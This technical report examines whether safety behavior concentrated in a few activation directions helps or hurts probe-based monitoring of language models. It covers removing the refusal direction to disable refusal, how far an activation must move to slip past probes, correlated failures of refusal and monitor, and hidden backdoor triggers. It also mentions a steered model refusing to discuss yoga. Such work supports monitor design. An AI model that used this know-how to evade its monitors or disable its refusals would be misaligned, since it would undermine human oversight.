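# Whether concentrated safety behavior in language models helps or hurts runtime monitoring

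## What it means for safety behavior to be concentrated, and what a monitor reads

Large language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Because some users get around the refusal training, many companies also run a monitor, a separate system that checks conversations and flags those that look harmful. Some monitors read the text of the conversation, but this report is mainly about those that read the numbers inside the model while it runs.

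Several lines of research suggest that safety training changes these internal numbers in only a few simple ways. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think it helps monitoring, because a narrow signal is easy to find and a tiny classifier can use it to detect misuse with almost no extra computation. Others worry that a narrow mechanism gives an adversary a single target, and that defeating it may stop both the model from refusing and the monitor from detecting misuse. Much of the disagreement arises because "concentrated" can refer to at least four different properties and because the adversary is left unspecified.

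### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and refusal comes largely from this stage. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, post-training usually includes fine-tuning on examples of ideal answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's preferences between answers.

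Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. That vector is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries, and there are 32 layers. The running vector that passes up through the layers is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice:

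x′ = x + attention(x, and the same vectors for earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step uses several parallel units, called heads, to bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there for later layers to use and for a monitor to read, unless a later layer cancels it.

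A direction is a fixed vector in a model's activation space. How far an activation extends along it can represent a concept, such as whether the text is in French, or trigger a behavior.

The standard way to find a direction for refusal is subtraction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean. With activations of three numbers instead of thousands, and two requests of each kind, it looks like this:

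| Request | Activation | Extent along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (4, 3, 2) | 5.0 |
| Harmful 2 | (2, 1, 4) | 4.3 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1.3 |
| Harmless 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 2.0 |

The harmful mean is (3, 2, 3), the harmless mean is (1, 1, 1), and the difference is (2, 1, 2). This vector has length 3, so dividing it by 3 gives a direction of length 1, r = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The last column is the dot product of each activation with r, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The second and third entries of the activations do not separate the two groups. The first entry separates them by a gap of only 1, while the gap along r is about 2.3.

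A real model has one such difference for every layer and token position examined. Arditi and colleagues looked at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. The usual way to test this effect is direction removal, which sets the part of an activation lying along r to zero. For the first harmful request above, that turns (4, 3, 2) into (2/3, 4/3, −4/3), whose extent along r is 0. If the model then stops refusing, the direction helped cause the refusal. Arditi and colleagues found one direction that passed this test in each of 13 open chat models, though later measurements have complicated this result.

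The refusal direction is the direction along which activations differ most consistently between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. Researchers compute it by sorting requests into harmful and harmless groups and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's. Because a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests, the harmful requests and the refused requests are almost the same set. Subtraction alone therefore cannot show whether the resulting vector represents recognizing harm, deciding to refuse, or some mixture. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that the vector can reflect mere word choice when the means are taken at the instruction itself.

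### Four meanings of "concentrated"

The most common meaning is few directions. Take a set of requests, run them through the model before and after safety training, and record how each activation changed. Effective rank is the number of directions needed to capture a stated share of the variation in those changes. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, sets the share at 95% and defines the effective rank as the smallest k for which

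σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 × (the sum of all the σ²)

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how strongly the changes extend along each direction, from strongest to weakest. If the strongest direction accounts for 90% of the variation and the next ones for 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the effective rank is 3, since two directions reach only 94%.

This number describes activations. People also compute ranks for the change in a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and the two are easy to confuse. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that weight changes from fine-tuning do have a few strong directions, but instruction tuning does not stand out from training on Wikipedia or code, and training on scrambled text produces the most concentrated change. A concentrated weight update is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to safety.

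"Concentrated" can also mean that a few attention heads, neurons or layers carry the behavior. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training, using two such pairs. In one pair, copying the MLP weights produced 19 refusals on 30 harmful prompts from one benchmark, while copying the attention weights produced 5. When they added MLP blocks four layers at a time, picking the most useful remaining block at each step, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. The test sets were small, with at most 30 prompts per condition in the main experiments. The blocks' effects were also not simply additive, since adding another safety-trained block could lower refusal in five of the six searches.

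Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found the concentration at a different depth. Across 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, they measured how much each MLP step pushes the residual stream toward refusal words, and how much stronger that push is for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive push before post-training and 64% after. This need not contradict the transplant result. Zong and colleagues asked which weights carry refusal into another model, whereas Weng and colleagues asked where the push toward refusal words becomes visible, and a middle layer may well compute something that late layers turn into words. A claim that refusal sits in a few layers therefore needs to include how those layers were identified.

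Safety behavior that lies along a few directions can still come from many components, because heads in many layers can write along the same direction. Nakamura points out that effective rank does not detect this, since a distributed, non-linear computation that writes into a small set of directions still tests as low-rank. For example, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for the attention heads that contribute most to a shared refusal direction. Those heads were in the last fifth of the network in the Llama and Qwen models, but were spread from about 12% to 60% of the way up in the Gemma model.

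Safety behavior can also be concentrated in a few token positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. They used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions of safety-trained models differed from those of their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models that reason before answering. The push toward refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the visible answer.

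The training data may link positions and directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that refusal examples that open with the same tokens can produce nearly one-dimensional changes in activation. If that holds up, what looks like a fundamental property of how models represent refusal is partly a by-product of training on examples that all start with the same apology.

For security, the most important sense of "concentrated" is a lack of causal redundancy. A behavior is causally redundant if it survives when one of the mechanisms producing it is removed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) accept the evidence that refusal involves several directions, but show that removing a single direction was still enough to disable refusal in four models. They call such a mechanism "fail-open", after the engineering term for systems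 such as a door that unlocks when the power goes out. Counting the directions therefore does not show whether any of them can produce refusal alone.

Nakamura's small test network also provides a counterexample, which is enough to show that robustness can't be reliably inferred from effective rank. Two versions of the network, each 128 units wide, had the same effective rank, about 40% of the width. After the 40 leading directions were removed, one version still obeyed its safety rule every time, while the other did so about 10% of the time. This was a toy network with three layers, so it is weak evidence of how often real models behave this way.

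Redundancy is awkward to test. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports refusal features (internal signals tied to refusing) that become active again when researchers remove a different feature upstream, which looks like a backup switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a less exciting reading of this kind of result. They removed components by degrees instead of all at once, on a task about judging facts, and found that 68 of 81 downstream directions responded along a straight line:

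response = own effect + γ × amount removed

The slope γ is fixed and existed before the removal. On this account, some parts of the network were already counteracting the removed signal, and removing it exposes their effect rather than switching anything on. The result may not carry over from factual judgments to refusal. But it does mean that a part becoming more active after a removal is poor evidence of a backup, and that a better test is whether the model still refuses.

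### Probes, text monitors and their errors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is their dot product, and b is a constant. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. If w is the direction from the earlier example, b is −3, and the threshold is 0, the harmful requests score 2.0 and 1.3 and the harmless ones score −1.7 and −1.0. In practice, developers fit w and b to labeled examples instead of setting w by subtraction, and the fitted w can point in a quite different direction from the refusal direction.

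A request has many tokens, each with its own activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of monitoring work at Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens as their simplest baseline. Other probes read only the last token, which is convenient but risky. *Before the Last Token* (2026) studies harmful prompts that such a probe misses even though earlier tokens contain evidence it could have used.

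A text monitor, unlike a probe, is a separate language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. Running one on all traffic takes a lot of compute, whereas a probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. Developers can also combine them in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares text monitors and probes on accuracy, compute use, and how early in a response they raise the alarm. Because a text monitor does not depend on the main model's activations, an input that distorts those activations won't necessarily affect it, though two models with similar training could still fail on the same inputs.

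A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that set off an alarm, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests that do not. Moving the alarm threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful and that a monitor catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Developers who run monitors on live traffic therefore worry a lot about false positives. Kramár and colleagues, for example, weight false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily when they choose a threshold.

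Many papers instead report AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is more useful where a paper gives it, because monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how much misuse they catch at that rate. A monitor that scores 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.90, and it can catch 90% of misuse with no false alarms. A monitor that scores 10% of harmless requests above every harmful one and the rest below all of them also has an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches nothing, because the threshold has to sit above every harmful request.

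### Which adversary

NIST sorts attackers by what they can do and by what they know. An attacker with query access can send prompts and read the replies. One with model control can change the weights, either because the developer has published them or because a service lets customers fine-tune the model. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about its internals, and a gray-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere in between.

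*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker adaptive if the attack draws on the output of a monitor like the one in use, and non-adaptive otherwise. An adaptive attacker may still be limited to writing prompts. Many text monitors are public, so the attacker can have an exact copy of the monitor without any access to the provider's systems. A probe that a company trains on a private model is harder to copy. Results are usually given as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output and, if there is a monitor, also get past it. A rate measured against non-adaptive attackers may be a poor predictor of the rate against adaptive ones.

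How serious the worry is depends on the adversary. Removing a direction requires access to the model's internals. Someone running an open model at home can have that access but faces no monitor, so the narrowness of refusal matters a great deal while the quality of the provider's probe is irrelevant. Shared failure is a problem for hosted models, where most adversaries can only write prompts.

Showing that removing one direction disables refusal does not by itself show that a hosted system has a shared weak point. That also requires evidence that prompts can affect the same direction. Coalson and Hong provide some evidence of this. They found that activations aligned less with the refusal direction under six types of adversarial prompt than under plain harmful requests, by up to 83%. This is a correlation, but together with the removal results it makes the concern hard to dismiss.

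### Two questions instead of one

Whether concentration helps or hurts monitoring depends on two separate facts: how narrow the safety behavior is, and whether the monitor reads that same narrow place. For a linear probe the dependence is exact. Let r be the refusal direction, with length 1, and remove it from an activation h. The probe's score becomes

new score = old score − (r·h) × (w·r)

Here r·h is how far the activation extended along the refusal direction r before the removal, and w·r is the overlap between the probe and that direction. In the running example the probe is the refusal direction, so the overlap is 1, and the first harmful request's score drops from 2 to −3, which means the probe misses it. A probe at right angles to r has an overlap of 0, so its score would stay the same even if the model had stopped refusing entirely. The formula applies only where the direction is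 removed. In a real model, later layers compute from the altered activation and may change in ways the formula does not cover, and an adversarial prompt does not act like a clean removal.

A monitor can therefore be robust even when refusal is narrow, provided its probe relies on something other than the refusal mechanism. One candidate is information about harm. Weng and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of base models, before any post-training, which suggests that this information does not depend on the refusal mechanism. It may not survive an attack, however. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* cites work by Ball and colleagues in which effective adversarial prompts suppressed the representation of harm as well. Broad, redundant refusal does not guarantee a robust monitor either, because a probe can still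 rely on one direction and fail while refusal still works.

The same paper treats refusal as a detector, counting each refusal as an alarm, and compares it with monitors that detect harm from the model's activations. Across 15 models, the monitors did no better than refusal at the same false-alarm rate. Even equal detection rates would not show whether the two catch the same requests. A probe that fires only when the model would have refused anyway can have an excellent AUROC but add no protection. A provider deciding whether to install a probe therefore needs to know its detection rate on the harmful requests that the model answered.

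## What theory predicts about detection, robustness and shared failure

Simple models can show how much a narrow safety mechanism might help or hurt a monitor. The models below treat activations as points scattered evenly around a mean and probes as flat boundaries between them. Real activations are messier, so the numbers illustrate how the effects scale and are not estimates for any real system.

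### How concentration saves labels

Suppose activations from harmless requests are scattered around one mean and those from harmful requests around another. Both scatters follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the means are Δ = 2σ apart. A developer with n labeled examples per class subtracts one sample mean from the other and uses the difference as a probe.

Each sample mean has an error with variance σ²/n in every direction, so the difference between them has an error with variance 2σ²/n. Over d dimensions these errors add up to a squared length of about 2dσ²/n, nearly all of it at right angles to the true difference. The squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore about

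cos² = Δ² / (Δ² + 2dσ²/n)

A probe only benefits from the part of the gap that lies along its own direction, which is Δ·cos. A random harmful score minus a random harmless score then has mean Δ·cos and standard deviation √2·σ, so

AUROC = Φ(Δ·cos / (√2·σ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With 200 examples per class and all 4,096 dimensions of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the error term is 40.96σ² and the signal term is 4σ², so the cosine is 0.30 and the AUROC is 0.66. If the developer already knows that the difference lies within a particular set of 16 directions, about as many as Nakamura measured for safety training, the error term drops to 0.16σ², the cosine rises to 0.98, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

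| Examples per class | AUROC, all 4,096 dimensions | AUROC, known 16 dimensions | Misuse caught at 1% false positives, all 4,096 | Same, known 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 2% | 26% |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 4% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 18% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 34% | 37% |

The formula depends on the number of dimensions, d, and the number of labeled examples, n, only through the ratio d/n, so going from 4,096 dimensions to 16 helps as much as having 256 times as many labels. The benefit at a low false-positive rate is larger than the AUROC suggests. With 200 examples, searching only the 16 dimensions catches about nine times as much misuse as searching all 4,096, but most of that advantage is gone with 20,000 examples per class.

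*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) derives the error rate of such a classifier when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The formula contains the same Δ² + 2d/n term, with Δ in units of σ. For the example with 200 labels, it gives an error rate of 38% in the full space and 16% in the narrow one. These figures assume the developer knows the shape of the noise. Having to estimate the shape as well raises the error rate by introducing a further factor of √(1 − d/2n) into the formula, which is about 0.95 with 20,000 examples per class. With 200 examples per class, there are more dimensions than examples, so the standard method does not work and the developer has to add regularization.

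*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) calls the underlying problem noise accumulation. Even if each entry of the mean is estimated accurately, the errors over thousands of uninformative dimensions can add up until the classifier is no better than guessing.

This benefit depends on finding the right 16 directions. If the chosen directions contain only half of the squared gap, the AUROC can't exceed 0.84, however many labels the developer collects. A probe trained on the full space reaches that level with 2,000 examples per class. The benefit also isn't specific to safety training, since Nakamura found that ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, have an effective rank only about two to three times that of the safety changes. Concentration probably matters most for new kinds of misuse, where a developer has a few dozen examples and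 can't wait for thousands.

### Spreading a signal over many directions

It's tempting to conclude that distributed safety behavior must be hard for a linear probe to detect. But the difference between two means is always a single vector. If training splits a gap of Δ evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each carries Δ/10, and the combined gap is

√(100 × (Δ/10)²) = Δ

A probe that gives all 100 directions equal weight recovers the whole gap. With enough labels it loses nothing.

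*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, shows that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for convex losses, which include the usual training objectives for linear probes. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that with two classes, the method removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that equalizes the variation in all directions. For this purpose, then, a signal made up of 100 directions is as easy to erase as one made up of a single direction.

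Detection gets worse if different kinds of misuse shift activations in different directions. Suppose there are four equally common kinds, and each shifts activations by 2σ along its own perpendicular direction. The average shift has length 2σ/√4 = σ, and each harmful request shifts activations by only σ along it. A probe along the average has an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.92 when all misuse shares one direction. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 9% of misuse instead of 37%. Four separate probes catch more, but their false positives add up. If each is limited to a false-positive rate of 0.25%, the four together catch about 22%.

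Effective rank captures this kind of variety. The four kinds of misuse produce an effective rank of 4, whereas a shift that is identical for every input has an effective rank of 1, even if it is the sum of many directions.

In the worst case, two kinds of misuse shift activations in opposite directions, so the means cancel and a linear probe trained on both kinds learns nothing, even though a probe for either kind alone would have an AUROC of 0.92. In X-rays, He and colleagues found a milder version of this. They took internal representations meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung and erased the information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Across all patients, a classifier trained on the erased representations then detected the tube less well than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. X-rays are very different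 from language models, but the same statistics apply, and a developer who reports one AUROC for all harmful requests could miss a similar pattern.

### How far an activation has to move

To calculate robustness, suppose m linear probes read the same activation, and the provider counts an alarm from any one of them as a detection. A harmful activation lies at distance δ from each probe's boundary, on the side that triggers the alarm. It escapes detection only if it crosses all m boundaries.

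Let w₁ to wₘ be vectors of length 1 pointing from the alarm side across each boundary, and let c be the cosine between any two of them. A movement v crosses every boundary if its dot product with each w is at least δ. Adding up these m conditions shows that the dot product of v with the sum of the w's is at least mδ. That sum has length √(m(1 + (m−1)c)). Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths,

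length of v ≥ δ·√(m / (1 + (m−1)c))

Moving straight along the sum achieves exactly this distance. For four probes the results are:

| Cosine between probes | Distance the activation must move |
|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 2δ |
| 0.5 | 1.26δ |
| 1 (identical) | δ |

Adding probes helps much less when they overlap. A hundred perpendicular probes require a movement of 10δ, but if the cosine between each pair is 0.5, the required movement never exceeds 1.41δ, however many probes there are.

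The calculation also assumes that every boundary stays at distance δ as the provider adds probes. If the provider instead divides one signal among m perpendicular directions, each boundary is only δ/√m away, and the total distance needed to cross them all is still δ. Spreading a fixed signal therefore makes it neither more robust nor harder to detect. Robustness improves when each probe has enough signal to detect the behavior on its own, which is the monitoring counterpart of causal redundancy.

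Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a closely related result about sets of models that are almost equally accurate. If an attacker shifts inputs by a distance η in the worst direction for one linear model, another model's safety margin shrinks by η times the cosine between the two models' weights. A second probe at a cosine of 0.5 to the first therefore loses half as much margin as the first. They also ran experiments on decision trees, which are not linear, and the trees whose predictions differed most from those of the attacked tree kept the most accuracy.

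Perpendicular probes offer less protection when boundaries curve. *TRS* (2021) shows that two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their boundaries lie arbitrarily close together, so one small change to an input crosses both. Low joint failure also requires smoothness, meaning that the gradients change slowly from one input to the next. Under one standard attack on images of handwritten digits, a group of networks trained only for perpendicular gradients classified 0% correctly, while a group also trained for smoothness classified 93% correctly.

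These distances are for movements in the worst possible direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions, because a random movement extends only slightly along any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64. This suggests that a probe would tolerate harmless variation in the input if that variation acted like isotropic noise, but typos do not. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typos rotate the activation sharply at the affected token and much less at later ones, which degrades probes that read a single position. Reading the activation later in the sequence closed 95% of the performance gap.

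There is also a general reason to doubt claims of very robust detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches the neighborhood of an input for a point that the detector accepts and returns that point's label. This takes far too much computation to use in practice, but the theorem can help check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The theorem is about detecting tampered inputs, which is a different task from detecting harmful ones, so it doesn't rule out a robust harm monitor. It does suggest that a provider's claim to have one needs close scrutiny.

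### When refusal and monitor fail together

A hosted model's misuse protection fails when the model answers a harmful request and the monitor misses it. Suppose each fails on a share p of harmful requests, and let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Then

share on which both fail = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p = 5%, the correlation matters enormously:

| Correlation of failures | Both fail | Share of refusal failures the monitor catches | Average attempts until both fail |
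|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% | 38 |
| 1 (always together) | 5% | 0% | 20 |

The monitor has the same 95% detection rate in every row, yet in the last row it adds nothing. The attempts column treats each attempt as a random draw. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the column overstates how many attempts they would need. Even so, it shows that independence gives a provider that suspends suspicious accounts many more chances to act. The monitor raises about 380 alarms before the first success in the first row, and 19 in the last.

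A less accurate monitor can also beat a more accurate one if its failures are independent of refusal failures. If such a monitor misses 10% of misuse instead of 5%, it and refusal both fail on 0.5% of harmful requests. That is about a fifth of the joint failure rate for the more accurate monitor if its failures have a 0.5 correlation with refusal failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about AI safety research as a whole. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, using theoretical analysis rather than measured failures, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them.

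Failures can be correlated without any shared mechanism. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to catch, perhaps because the wording is obscure. Suppose also that refusal and the monitor each miss half of these, independently of each other, and catch everything else. Each then fails on 5% of harmful requests. But both fail on 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all harmful requests, and the correlation is 0.47. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a theory of this effect for safety-critical software, where engineers sometimes commission several versions of a program and hope that their bugs won't coincide. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions developed by different methods and shows that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If a different 10% of requests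 were hard for the monitor, it and refusal would never fail together.

Correlated failures alone don't show that refusal and the monitor rely on the same direction. To test this, a provider has to remove the direction or compare the failures on requests of equal difficulty.

Recent results suggest that it is a poor default to assume AI systems fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers ran programs written by AI agents on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, where independence predicts about 115. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a much stronger effect for two agents that run on the same model. They failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks, and both failed on 36.3%, where independence predicts 14.6%, a correlation of about 0.92. Agents that never saw each other's output showed the same effect,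 so passing mistakes between agents can't explain all of it. Agents on models from different vendors still failed together far more often than chance, though less often than agents sharing a model.

These are failures at ordinary tasks, and a probe is not a second agent, but the same-model result is still a concern because a probe reads the same activations that produce the refusal. A text monitor shares less with the main model, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes and separate classifiers appear to pick up complementary signals.

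Treating the overlap between two directions as if it were the correlation between two failures exaggerates the danger. Suppose the model refuses when an activation extends far enough along r, the probe fires when it extends far enough along w, and harmful activations vary isotropically. If each fails on 5% of harmful requests and the cosine between r and w is 0.5, both fail on about 1.2%, well below the 2.6% in the table. Reaching 2.6% takes a cosine of about 0.8. These figures assume ordinary variation between requests. An adversarial prompt that pushes activations against r could cause more joint failures, because at a cosine of 0.5 each push also lowers the probe's score by half the size of the push.

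Hsu and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on geometry. On any set of inputs, the error rates of two classifiers differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. Suppose refusal fails on 80% of a set of adversarial prompts, and the monitor's verdict matches the model's decision to refuse or answer on 90% of them. The monitor must then miss at least 70% of the set, whatever its AUROC in earlier tests. A provider can compute this bound from its logs.

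### What the simple models leave out

The most obvious omission so far is nonlinearity, since everything above represents a concept as a distance along a fixed direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that this is a fair approximation for some concepts but almost certainly not true of all of them. Some small networks, for instance, use different distances along one axis for different categories, so a larger value indicates a different category rather than more of the same one.

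A developer can respond with nonlinear probes, which would solve the case of two kinds of misuse that cancel out, but these probes also have limits. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only when a hidden trigger is present. If the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from chance, no probe trained on a feasible number of examples can do better than guessing on new inputs. This worst-case theorem does not show that training produces such triggers, and according to the paper, nonlinear probes may succeed on simpler triggers where linear ones fail.

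In the theoretical models, activations can also move anywhere, while most attackers can only write prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study steering, in which someone with access to a language model's internals adds a fixed vector to its activations. They prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering, because there are only countably many prompts and the activations they produce cover almost none of a continuous space. They also searched for prompts that reproduced steered activations in three open language models and found none that came close. They conclude that the ease of steering a model isn't evidence that prompts can do the same.

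That is a fair warning about experiments that remove the refusal direction, but the theorem rules out only exact matches. An attacker can get past a probe with any activation on the far side of its boundary, and that region is vast. Coalson and Hong found that adversarial prompts reduce activations' alignment with the refusal direction. Experiments are needed to measure how far prompts can move activations, and in how many directions at once. If prompts can reach only a small part of the space, the distances calculated above understate a monitor's robustness, because prompts may be unable to move activations along the shortest path across the boundary.

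Finally, the failure rates and correlations above describe a fixed mix of requests, but an attacker who learns which requests work will send more of them. The provider can respond by changing its probes. Hsu and colleagues propose keeping several equally accurate models in reserve and switching when an attack succeeds. Probes suit this well because they take little compute to train. But Hsu and colleagues' own theorem limits the benefit, since a replacement that points in the same direction as the old probe has the same weakness. They also found that the more distinct models an organization releases, the more an outsider can reconstruct about their training data. A provider that keeps its probes private mostly avoids this problem.

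## How few directions safety training changes

Much of the research on the concentration of safety behavior builds on a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They disabled refusal in 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by removing one direction from each. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, one model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

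The same direction seems to control refusal in many languages. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that a refusal direction computed from English requests can be used to disable refusal in other languages almost perfectly.

These results show that one direction can be enough to control refusal. They do not show whether other directions could do the same, or how much of the model changed during safety training. To measure that change, researchers have to compare a model before and after training.

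### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Nakamura shows that the difference in activations between a base model and its chat version on the same harmful requests reflects formatting as well as training. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while base models normally receive raw text. Part of the difference is therefore a response to the markers.

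Nakamura separated the two by running both models on the same requests, with and without the template, and comparing them in four ways:

| Comparison | What Nakamura subtracted | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Chat model with template − base model without | Training and formatting |
| Template-matched | Chat model with template − base model with template | Training |
| Formatting only | Chat model with template − chat model without | Formatting |
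| Control-subtracted | Template-matched change on each harmful request − average template-matched change on harmless requests | Training, as far as it affects harmful requests differently |

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the prompts were 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions. Nakamura read the activations at the last token of each prompt. Averaged over layers, the effective ranks (the number of directions that capture 95% of the variation) come out as follows:

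| Model | Entries per activation | Naive | Template-matched | Template-matched, shared mean subtracted | Control-subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,096 | 46 | 12 | 78 | 41 |
| Gemma | 3,584 | 34 | 17 | 76 | 43 |
| Qwen | 3,584 | 34 | 16 | 80 | 59 |

Matching the template lowers the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so the naive comparison makes training look less concentrated than it is. Individual layers vary a lot around the averages. In Qwen, for example, the template-matched change takes 5 directions at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24. Sample size matters less. In one Llama layer, the count was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it had nearly leveled off.

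The number of directions jumps from about 15 to almost 80 when the shared shift is removed, because training shifts the activations for all harmful requests in roughly the same way and this shift accounts for most of the variation. For example, if the shared shift accounts for 94% of the variation and 80 other directions split the remaining 6% equally, each of the 80 accounts for 0.075%. Reaching 95% then takes the shared shift and 14 others, for an effective rank of 15. Once the shared shift is removed, reaching 95% of what remains takes 76 of the 80. Nakamura's measurements are consistent with this explanation. When the required share is 80% instead of 95%, a single direction is enough in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and Qwen needs only slightly more.

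This shared shift has little to do with harm. It is much the same on harmless requests, so a monitoring probe can't use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The strongest direction of the template-matched change has a cosine with the refusal direction of only 0.34 in Llama, 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. These values are well above the roughly 0.01 typical of two random directions in a space this large, but far from a match. After Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmless requests, the cosines rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

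Nakamura attributes the shared shift to leftover effects of formatting. It could also come from training the model to act as an assistant, since a chat version differs from its base by all of post-training, not just safety training. Either way, the figures of 12, 17 and 16 directions mostly reflect something other than safety. The control-subtracted figures of roughly 40 to 60 directions are probably more relevant to monitor developers, though they are still only 1% to 2% of the available dimensions.

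Nakamura's ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, took only about 31 to 37 directions in Llama and Gemma, so a low effective rank isn't specific to safety training. The effective rank alone can't show which directions affect refusal.

### Removing the leading directions

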